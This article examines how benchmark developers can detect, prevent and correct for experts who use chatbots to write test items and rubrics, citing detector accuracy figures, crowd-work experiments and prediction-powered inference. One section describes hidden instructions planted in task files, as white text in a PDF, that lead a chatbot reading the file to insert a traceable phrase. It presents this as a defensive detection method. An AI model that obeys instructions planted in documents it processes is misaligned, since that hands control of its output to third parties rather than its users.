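In the eye-hospital experiment by Sharma and colleagues, doctors took about as long to edit a chatbot's draft as to write from scratch. Judging by the study's figures, though, they spent only about 21 seconds on a draft they left unchanged. Flagging very fast answers might therefore catch some unedited drafts, but it couldn't separate edited drafts from original writing.

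Some vendors already collect such records. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, a company spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. She also said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate models' output. But software on a work computer can't detect a chatbot's answer on a phone. Nobody appears to have published error rates for any of these signals among experts who write test items, so they are better grounds for questioning a writer than for dismissing one.

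### Hidden instructions in the task

A developer can also hide an instruction in the material that a writer receives. A person won't notice it, but a chatbot that reads the file may follow it and leave a recognisable phrase in its answer. Rao and colleagues developed this method for peer review, where the file is the paper. It has three steps:

1. The organisers draw a phrase at random for each paper, such as a citation to an invented source.
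2. They hide an instruction in the PDF to include that phrase in the review, for example in white text on a white background.
3. They search the finished review for the phrase.

The random draw protects honest reviewers. Because the organisers choose the phrase without regard to anyone's style, they can calculate the chance of a coincidence in advance. A detector's false-positive rate, by contrast, depends on how people write, which varies and changes over time.

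The more reviews there are, the longer the list needs to be to keep chance matches rare. One version of the method tells the model to open with one of 1,200 possible phrases, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". If every reviewer began with a phrase from the list, about eight in 10,000 human reviews would match the chosen one by chance. The version with invented citations has 109,989 possibilities, so the expected number of chance matches would be below one even if every reviewer cited a source from the list.

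In tests with several chatbots, the invented citation appeared in 98.6% of model-written reviews on average. More than 94% of the reviews that contained a hidden phrase still had it after another model paraphrased them.

ICML's organisers used a version of this method in 2026 and described it in a blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, which gives more than 14 billion possible pairs. Even a reviewer who happened to use 20 phrases from the list would match the paper's pair only about once in 76 million reviews. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance of any false flag among all the reviews written under the ban. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text.

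They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. Fifty-one of these reviewers each had violations in more than half of their reviews.

The method is much weaker at finding everyone who used a model, which helps explain why ICML flagged so few reviews compared with the number of reviewers who admitted breaking the ban. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but only when they were given the file. The hidden instructions were also publicly known for nearly the whole review period.

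Benchmark developers could hide instructions for a chatbot in a patient record or contract that experts have to write about. If experts invent their own cases, developers can only hide this text in the task instructions. That might still work, since many of the crowdworkers in 2023 copied their instructions, presumably into a chatbot. But an expert who writes their own prompt, such as a request for ten criteria on chest pain, would unknowingly avoid the hidden text.

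### Scoring labels without knowing the right answers

Methods based on wording can't detect model use when workers submit a choice between options, such as which of two answers is better. Checking whether workers agree with each other doesn't help either, because workers who all copy the same chatbot score well on it.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead score workers by how much they agree beyond what a model's answers predict. The method works as follows:

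1. Several workers answer the same questions.
2. The developer has a language model answer the questions too, and groups them by the model's answer.
3. Within each group, a worker gains a point for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague about the same question.
4. The worker loses a point if their answer to that question also agrees with the colleague's answer to a different question in the group.
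5. The developer averages the results and weights each group by how often the model gave that answer.

For a question with two possible answers, the expected score within a group is

score = chance of agreeing on the same question − chance of agreeing on two different questions

In an invented example, workers label comments as toxic or harmless, and one group contains all the comments that the model called toxic. Two honest workers each call 60% of these comments toxic, and they agree about the same comment 80% of the time. If each labeled a different comment from this group, they would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. It is above zero because both workers noticed something about the individual comments that the model's label doesn't capture.

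A worker who copies the model calls every comment in the group toxic. This worker agrees with an honest colleague 60% of the time, whether they judge the same comment or different ones, and so scores zero. Two workers who both copy the model always agree, even on different comments, so they also score zero.

A chatbot doesn't always repeat its answer, so the labels a developer gets from it won't exactly match those of a worker who copied from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that, after accounting for the model's answer, honest workers agree with each other more than they agree with copiers, and more than copiers agree with each other. If that holds, honest work earns the highest score.

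The researchers checked the assumption with five language models and real human labels. It generally held when the developer and the cheating workers used the same model, but could fail when their models differed. If a developer doesn't know which model the workers used, the researchers suggest scoring each worker against several models and keeping the lowest score.

One data set contained 3,459 social media comments that workers on Mechanical Turk had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Two ordinary labellers and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had chosen the answer they preferred in each pair. The researchers treated these workers as honest, replaced up to a fifth of them with simulated workers who copied GPT-4, and added others who answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer.

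On the preference data, the method separated real workers from simulated cheats with an AUC of 0.85, while four other methods reached at most 0.70. On the comments, its AUC was 0.85 to 0.94, only 0.01 or 0.02 above the best alternative. An AUC of 0.85 means a random cheat scores higher than a random honest worker 15% of the time, so the scores are more useful for finding doubtful batches of data than for accusing individuals.

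The weaker assumption also covers only workers who, on each question, either do the work, copy the model or guess. It doesn't cover people who combine their own opinion with the model's answer, as experts do when they edit a draft. Protecting against this requires the model's answer to account for nearly all of the agreement between a copier's answers and both the truth and other copiers' answers, and in the tests it didn't.

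The method also needs several people to answer the same questions, while many expert-written items have a single author. It could work better when a panel of experts votes on which criteria matter. Zhang and colleagues describe a preliminary version for written reviews, in which GPT-4 first converts each review into 19 numbers, but they leave large-scale testing to future work. If models become better judges than people, the remaining agreement between workers might reflect shared human mistakes.

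### Whether detectors are reliable enough

The rules for OpenAI contractors that Cox quotes forbid reviewers from using detectors because "They are not reliable." But researchers use Pangram, a detector, to estimate how much of a conference's reviews or a newspaper's articles came from models. Much of this disagreement is about what detectors are used for. At ICML, the organisers refused to punish anyone based on a general detector, but Kim, Deng and colleagues used one to estimate how common model use was under each policy.

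The contractors' rules are right about individual cases. A person can lose their income over a flag, and the flagged text may be a short technical comment written in their second language. The accuracy figures for 750-word documents don't apply to such text. Reviewers also can't easily check a detector's error rate on their own project.

But the rules are out of date if they mean that detectors can't recognise text straight from a chatbot. The best detectors do this very well, and probably better than the rules' alternative of having reviewers look for typical wording, punctuation and speed. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers did much the same and wrongly flagged half the human-written articles. Contractors may well have more experience with chatbots, but their employers would have to test them to know.

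One of Cox's sources described online channels where reviewers post an example and ask whether it is AI, and said the answer is usually yes. That could mean reviewers post only clear cases, or that they have become too suspicious.

Judging the overall pattern rather than a single clue makes sense if the clues are independent. Fluent wording, tidy punctuation and quick work can all come from being an experienced writer. A flag from a good detector, combined with a log showing that the finished answer appeared all at once, is stronger evidence because a person's writing style doesn't affect whether they paste.

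Detection is less reliable when people try to hide their use of a model. When Russell and colleagues had o1-Pro's articles rewritten to seem more human, the share that GPTZero caught fell from 77% to 47%. Pangram still caught 90%, and the experienced readers' vote caught all of them. These results are for particular 2025 versions, and both the detectors and the ways of evading them have changed since. Experts who are banned from using models have a reason to hide it, so any estimate of model use that assumes a detector's usual catch rate will probably be too low.

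### Mixed human and model text

Experts probably combine a chatbot's text with their own more often than they submit its answer untouched, and detectors are much worse at recognising the combined text. Perrone and Romano started with 1,800 human texts and had four small open models write new text on the same topics, rewrite the human texts, and rewrite their own output. They then set each detector to a false-positive rate of 1%.

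The two best detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is. They detected most of the text that a model had written and then rewritten (78% and 83%), but far less of the human-written text that a model had rewritten. The table compares them with the newer systems that Desai and colleagues tested on other documents.

| Detector | Fully model-written text caught | Human text caught after a model edited or rewrote it |
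|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97% | 81% |

The newer detectors are clearly better, but they still miss about a fifth of the edited texts. In a set of 1,000 items where 20 (2%) are human text rewritten by a model, the older detectors would catch three to six of the 20 and wrongly flag about ten human-written items, so between 61% and 76% of the flagged items would be false positives.

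Detecting model-assisted text is difficult partly because definitions of it differ. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model, including documents in which the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on these documents. Two detectors could therefore report very different shares of model-assisted text in the same test set, even if both were correct by their own definitions.

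Many detectors also have a label for mixed text. On the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, counting that label as model use made Pangram's false-positive rate much higher. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident judgments. Using the label to catch more assisted items will therefore also lead a developer to accuse more innocent writers.

A benchmark that allows models to polish text but not draft it needs a detector that can distinguish the two. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested four detectors on student essays at eight levels of assistance, from unaided writing to fully generated text that another model had disguised. One detector separated unaided essays from fully generated ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. When the researchers treated essays that a model had corrected or rewritten as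 acceptable, all four detectors caught far fewer of the forbidden essays at a false-positive rate of 5%, and some caught almost none. The detectors responded to a model's effect on the wording, which is little evidence of whether the student or the model developed the ideas.

Real collaboration may be even harder to detect. Researchers make most test documents for mixed authorship artificially, by giving a model a finished human text and a fixed instruction. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) instead used logs of people writing with a model. According to Perrone and Romano's summary, the artificial documents misrepresented how much of the text came from the model, how often the authorship switched, and how different the two styles were. Error rates from artificial documents may therefore not apply to text an expert wrote through a long exchange with a chatbot.

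In the opposite mixture, a person writes up a model's ideas in their own words. This is the most worrying mixture for rubrics, because the model has still influenced what the test rewards and a detector of model-written prose should find nothing. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately where a text's ideas came from. When people had written stories from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the source of the ideas in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

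The result for Fable 5.2 is impressive, but it may not carry over to grading criteria. Detectors attribute ideas to a model when a text spells out its themes and morals, and to a person when it contains precise technical detail. A medical rubric has no moral to spell out, and it contains a lot of technical detail whether its ideas came from a person or a model.

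## Preventing assisted authoring and correcting for it

Detectors miss much of the text that people and chatbots write together, so preventing writers from using a chatbot is safer than trying to detect it afterwards. The best evidence on prevention comes from crowdworkers. In its second experiment, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of a task that involved summarising a medical abstract.

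The versions combined three levels of request with three levels of difficulty in copying the abstract. Some workers got no request about models, some got an indirect request to use their own words, and the rest got a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or similar tools, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image that workers couldn't copy from, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of model-written summaries, calculated by averaging the classifier's probabilities.

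| Request | No hurdle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle reduced the estimate by over 40%. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered it by about 6 percentage points and each hurdle by 7 or 8. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the individual estimates are imprecise. For example, the 24.0% for a direct request alone is not clearly different from 27.6%.

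The real reduction may have been larger. If the classifier's false-positive rate was about 9%, as it may have been in the first experiment, the prevalence formula gives true shares of roughly 21% without any measures and 8% with the direct request and the image.

Hurdles seem to work by making a chatbot less convenient. Overall, workers who admitted using a model finished 22% faster than the others, but they were not significantly faster when there was a hurdle. An expert writing 40 grading criteria would still save time by retyping a chatbot's list, so blocking pasting would probably deter experts less. The image hurdle is out of date, since ChatGPT became able to read images while the researchers were writing their paper.

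### What the precautions cost

Direct requests lowered the share of important words that workers kept from the abstract by 5.8%. The drop was similar (6.2%) among summaries classified as human-written, so the decrease in chatbot summaries wasn't the only cause. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract. Copying raises the score on their measure, so the summaries may have been less literal but just as informative. A benchmark team that bans models should still expect some reference answers to be less complete.

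The direct request also made workers less likely to admit using a model. According to the preprint of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the share who admitted it fell from 15.8% to 3.0% when the request was the only measure, while the classifier's estimate of model use barely fell. A developer who relied on workers' reports would have concluded that the request had nearly stopped model use.

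Blocking pasting removes one of the best signs of model use. With a direct request and pasting blocked, the researchers' two strict tests flagged nobody, but one of them relies on blank lines in pasted text, so it can't work without pasting.

Xu and Malkin got worse results from 51 people on Mechanical Turk when they blocked pasting than when they allowed it. They estimate that at least 27.5% still used a model, far fewer than the 83.7% they flagged without the block. But 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% left no record of their typing, which suggests they had tampered with the page. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it. Experts might react better to a block, since data from Mechanical Turk is poor anyway.

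Xu and Malkin also asked 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI. They flagged none of these participants, compared with 4 of 50 without the request, but the difference could easily be chance. The request had a clearer effect on AI agents. Claude's browser agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused every time when the survey included a request for answers without AI. A written ban may therefore stop some software from doing the work, as long as the software reads it.

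### What researchers do, and what happens to rule-breakers

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 31 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers had taken precautions beforehand:

- 21 warned workers about using models.
- 19 used attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch careless people.
- 10 blocked copying and pasting.
- 6 used CAPTCHA puzzles.

All 31 researchers who took precautions still found model-written answers. The paper reports precautions only for researchers who had noticed such answers, so this doesn't show that the precautions failed. Ordinary attention checks were probably the least useful precaution, because chatbots can pass them. Velutharambath and colleagues add that warning workers not to use a model can give them the idea of using one.

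Workers have little reason to obey a ban that nobody enforces. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. In 60 submissions with a payment decision, the worker's conversation with ChatGPT included the study's ban on AI. The researchers running those studies approved and paid for all 60.

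ChatGPT helped with only 1% of 712,930 submissions. This is compatible with the much higher estimates for summaries, because the 1% figure covers every kind of study, including many that give people little reason to use a chatbot. The figure may be too low, since most of these workers also used other AI services, and the researchers didn't have records from those.

Five percent of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them lowered the overall rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend vetting workers across many studies as well as checking single answers. A benchmark team could vet its experts by giving each one a supervised trial task.

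Limiting how much each contributor writes would also reduce the contamination any one person can cause. If 38 experts contribute equally, one who uses a chatbot for everything contaminates 2.6% of the test set. Without a limit, a single prolific contractor could contaminate a fifth of it. But a limit would help less if many experts use models, as they may, since more than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers admitted breaking a ban.

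### Measures for expert writers

Much less is known about which measures work for paid experts.

| Measure | Has it been tested? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing sessions | Apparently not for test items | Expensive for long tasks |
| Recorded edit history | Yes, for detecting pasted text from crowdworkers | Misses retyped text |
| Pay by time | Apparently not | Only removes the reward for speed |
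| Contract ban | Yes, with conference reviewers | Many people break it |
| Material from before late 2022 | Yes, for measuring detectors' errors | Test leakage and outdated content |
| Disclosure for each item | Partly, through crowdworkers' self-reports | People underreport |

Supervised sessions should provide the strongest assurance against assisted authoring. Rilla and colleagues describe options for online studies ranging from blocked pasting to live video calls in which participants answer aloud and a researcher writes down what they say. Live calls would suit rubrics quite well, since a physician could read a case and name the criteria aloud in half an hour, and a human editor could tidy the wording later. Calls would be impractical for a ProfBench task that takes 10 to 20 hours, though a team could supervise only the choice of criteria and leave the written justifications for later.

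Xu and Malkin suggest two cheaper substitutes, screen recording and the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams, but they did not test either one. With both, an expert could still read a chatbot's answer off a phone.

**A recorded edit history** is useful when a developer asks for it before the work starts, because nobody can reconstruct one afterwards. It won't stop everyone, since about 9% of the participants in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* submitted text from elsewhere despite deterrents.

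**Paying by time** makes sense, but there is little evidence that it works. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common on better-paid studies, even after they adjusted for length. Better-paid studies may be harder, so this doesn't show that higher pay encourages people to use a chatbot, but it does suggest that good pay alone won't prevent chatbot use.

Contract bans have the best evidence that they work. ICML randomly assigned its policies to some reviewers, and more of the reviews under the ban appeared human-written. But bans work poorly if the buyer doesn't check the submitted work. Translation agencies delivered machine drafts to both WMT and FLORES-101, even though the rules clearly prohibited them.

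Material written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is almost certainly free of its influence. Old exam questions or teaching cases could supply both questions and answers. However, anything published is likely to be in models' training data, so a developer would need unpublished material, such as a hospital's internal exams. Some old answers may also be outdated, because medical guidelines and laws change. An early date doesn't rule out machine translation either, since the Czech references were from 2020.

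**Disclosure for each item** would let a developer calculate the contaminated share directly, if writers were honest. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend recording which tool a person used, what for, and how much they relied on it. But people may underreport their use. Sehgal and colleagues observed weekly ChatGPT users and found that 68% had used it on a study at least once. In a separate sample of Prolific workers, about 63% used ChatGPT weekly, but only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. If the weekly users in both samples behaved alike, the true figure in the second would be at least 43%.

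Anonymity may not help much. Sehgal and colleagues gave other workers lists of statements and asked only how many were true, so nobody had to reveal which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a statement about using AI gave an estimate of 14%, not significantly higher than the 11%. Even with 1,996 people, the interval ran from 10% to 19%, so this method would be too imprecise for a team of 38 experts.

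### Privacy and fairness to writers

Monitoring is more intrusive for professionals than for most crowdworkers, because a physician's screen may show patient records and a lawyer's may show a client's documents. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to record only how text was entered, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. This protects writers but discards useful evidence. Xu and Malkin's method, for example, relied partly on what people had copied and pasted to distinguish moving a few words from pasting in a paragraph written elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to record pasted text only inside the writing tool and to tell writers in advance.

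Records of typing can also lead to false accusations. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* warns that fast typists and people working from notes get flagged by mistake. Many experts work from notes, and a professor who pastes from a file of old teaching cases may look just like someone pasting from a chatbot. Before dismissing a writer, a benchmark team could ask to see the notes or pay the writer to produce one more item under supervision.

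Bans are also harder on people who write in a second language. Letting them write in their first language and paying a human translator would keep their work independent of language models, though it costs more and the translator might use machine translation. Dictation is another option for people who speak the language better than they write it.

Explaining what the text is for may persuade some writers to work unaided. Janet Xu, who co-wrote the survey in which 34% of participants said they used models, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that many participants who never used them gave moral reasons, such as not wanting to do the research a disservice. Contractors who don't know they are writing a test don't have that reason to avoid models.

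### Separate scores, replaced items and extra references

If a test set already contains assisted items, the simplest correction is to report one score for those items and another for the human-written ones. In the earlier worked example, system A could have the higher overall average even though system B does better on the human-written items (66% against 60%).

This only works if the first group is human-written. An item should count as verified only if there is evidence of how someone wrote it, such as a supervised session. Passing a detector is not enough. The verified group will often be small. With 100 items, A's score of 60% has a margin of error of almost 10 points.

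A developer can also remove suspect items, but imperfect detection limits the benefit. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are assisted, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Removing every flagged item leaves 80 assisted items among 872, so the assisted share falls from 20% to about 9%. Removal can also change what the test covers, for instance if most flagged items come from one specialty. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after any filtering. If the ranking changes, the developer shouldn't rely on the original one.

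Rewriting suspect items keeps the test's coverage. The new writer should start from the question without seeing the old answer or rubric, because someone who edits a chatbot's list tends to keep its criteria. If a chatbot also wrote the question, the question should be replaced too.

Extra reference answers from unrelated sources reduce the influence of any one contaminated reference. In the English–Czech case, averaging the BLEU scores against the agency's post-edited reference and the first new translation removes Online-B's false lead over CUNI-DocTransformer (36.1 and 36.2). Adding the second new translation puts CUNI-DocTransformer ahead by 1.3 points, which agrees with the human raters.

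How much protection several references provide depends on how a developer combines them. With several references, BLEU usually gives credit for matching any of them, so Online-B would still benefit from the contaminated one. Three experts who consult the same chatbot also provide much less protection than three who don't, because their references aren't independent.

### Estimating the bias from a verified subset

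Replacing every suspect rubric may cost too much. With a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, a developer can replace a random sample and use it to correct the score on the whole test. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the method for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. The scientist uses the reliable measurements to estimate the predictions' average error, then subtracts it from the average prediction.

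For a contaminated test, the score under the existing rubric plays the part of the cheap prediction. The method would work as follows:

1. The developer randomly selects some of the items.
2. Experts write new rubrics for those items under supervision.
3. The developer grades the system's answers to those items with both the old and the new rubrics.
4. The average difference between the two grades is the estimated bias, which the developer subtracts from the system's score on the remaining items.

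As a formula,

corrected score = old-rubric score on the remaining items − (old-rubric score − new-rubric score on the selected items)

Suppose a test has 1,000 items marked pass or fail, and experts write new rubrics for 100 of them. On the other 900, system A passes 70% under the old rubrics. On those 100, it passes 71 under the old rubrics and 63 under the new ones. The estimated bias is 71 − 63 = 8 percentage points, so A's corrected score is 70 − 8 = 62%.

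With *n* selected items and *N* remaining ones, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the difference / *n* + variance of the old-rubric score / *N*)

The variance of the difference depends on how many individual results changed. If ten passes became fails and two fails became passes, this variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The variance of the old-rubric score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With these variances, the margin is about 7.3 points.

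Using only the 100 new rubrics would give 63% with a margin of 9.5 points. The corrected estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 170 new rubrics alone. The uncorrected 70% has a margin of only 3 points, but that margin doesn't include the bias.

The method works less well when the old rubrics are a poor guide to the new ones. If 19 passes had become fails and 11 fails had become passes, the estimated bias would still be 8 points, but the margin would be 11 points. The developer would then do better to ignore the old rubrics. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a refined version that weights the easily obtained scores by how informative they are.

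### Where the correction fails

Other statisticians confirmed in *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) that the basic method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while an earlier method's intervals require very strong assumptions to do so. The basic method is now common in AI evaluation, where researchers use a small set of human grades to correct a large set of model grades. Correcting for contaminated rubrics uses the same arithmetic but depends on several conditions.

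The selected items must be a random sample. If experts rewrite only the rubrics that look suspicious, the estimate will overstate the bias in the rest of the test. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method used in AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, although some newer ones allow items to be chosen based on earlier results.

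Each system also needs its own correction. Suppose system B passes 68% under the old rubrics, and the new rubrics lower its score by only 2 points because it has no link to the generator. Its corrected score is 66%, above A's 62%. A developer who applied A's 8-point correction to B to save money would get 60% and wrongly conclude that A was better. Subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change their order, so it can't fix a ranking that contamination has reversed.

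In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real example of this kind of failure, with a biased grader rather than biased rubrics. Fiedler compared two models on multiple-choice biology questions, using a third model as the grader and correcting its grades with the formula used to estimate prevalence from a detector's flags. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, the result favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. The grader was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for one model than for the other.

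Even with separate corrections, 100 new rubrics may be too few to show whether a 4-point difference between systems A and B is real. With 400, the margin of error for A's score would still be about 5 points, though comparing the two systems item by item can reduce the uncertainty.

The estimated bias may also include ordinary disagreement between experts. If the new writers are stricter than the original writers, every system's score will fall, whether or not a chatbot helped with the old rubrics. A larger fall for A than for B is therefore better evidence of contamination than A's fall alone. The method can't correct for bias in the choice of questions, because the old and new rubrics apply to the same questions. If a chatbot suggested the topics, the developer needs a separate set of questions that experts chose unaided.

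### The case for allowing assistance

Some of this effort may be misplaced, because model assistance can improve a test. In the studies of summaries and eye surgery, assisted texts were more complete than unaided ones. A chatbot can remind an expert of a drug interaction or turn a second-language writer's notes into clear English. A ban loses those benefits and mostly restrains honest people. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns against equating model use with cheating, and raises the question of whether text written with a spellchecker would count as synthetic.

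Experts also increasingly use models in their ordinary work. If a lawyer drafts contracts with a chatbot every day, a test written without one might seem artificial. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 120 researchers answered a question about crowdworkers using models. Of these, 61 described situations in which some use was acceptable, most often for polishing language, and only 14 said it was never acceptable.

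These are good arguments for tests of correctness, where anyone can check the answer against something other than its author's opinion. For a question about the maximum safe dose of a drug, carefully checking a chatbot's suggestion against the official guidance may produce a better answer key than relying on memory alone. The check has to use a source other than a language model, since other models may make the same mistake.

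They are weaker for tests of independent judgment, such as judging which considerations matter most in a difficult case. Such a test measures whether a model's priorities match those of experts, and agreement shows much less if the model suggested the experts' priorities. This is true even though lawyers now work with chatbots. A developer may reasonably want to compare a model with a lawyer who uses a chatbot, but should say that this is the standard, not the judgment of lawyers alone.

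Many rubrics test both facts and judgment. Whether a response "states the correct dose" is a matter of fact, while the decision to give that criterion more weight than a kind explanation is a judgment. As a compromise, experts could write and save their own criteria first, then look at a chatbot's suggestions and add any they find useful. The developer could report scores on the original criteria and on the expanded list. This would keep both the wider coverage and an independent version, but it depends on experts not consulting a chatbot before they write their own criteria.

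### Assistance from an unrelated model

A publisher who allows assistance could require writers to use a language model unrelated to the models under test. This would remove the most direct form of self-bias, because no tested model would be graded against its own draft. The publisher could also require writers to disclose assistance for each item. Other researchers could then compare scores on assisted and unassisted items, or leave out the assisted ones when testing a model related to the one the writers used.

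Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and a consideration that most of them overlook would probably be missing from the rubric whichever model the expert used to help write it. A test with such a rubric might rank two models fairly and still overstate how well both match experts.

A generator that is unrelated to the tested models at first may not stay that way. Developers use a test for years, and a later model may have learned from the generator's output without its developer saying so. Giving writers different generators would limit this problem to part of the test. Tests of judgment would still need some items that experts wrote without any model.
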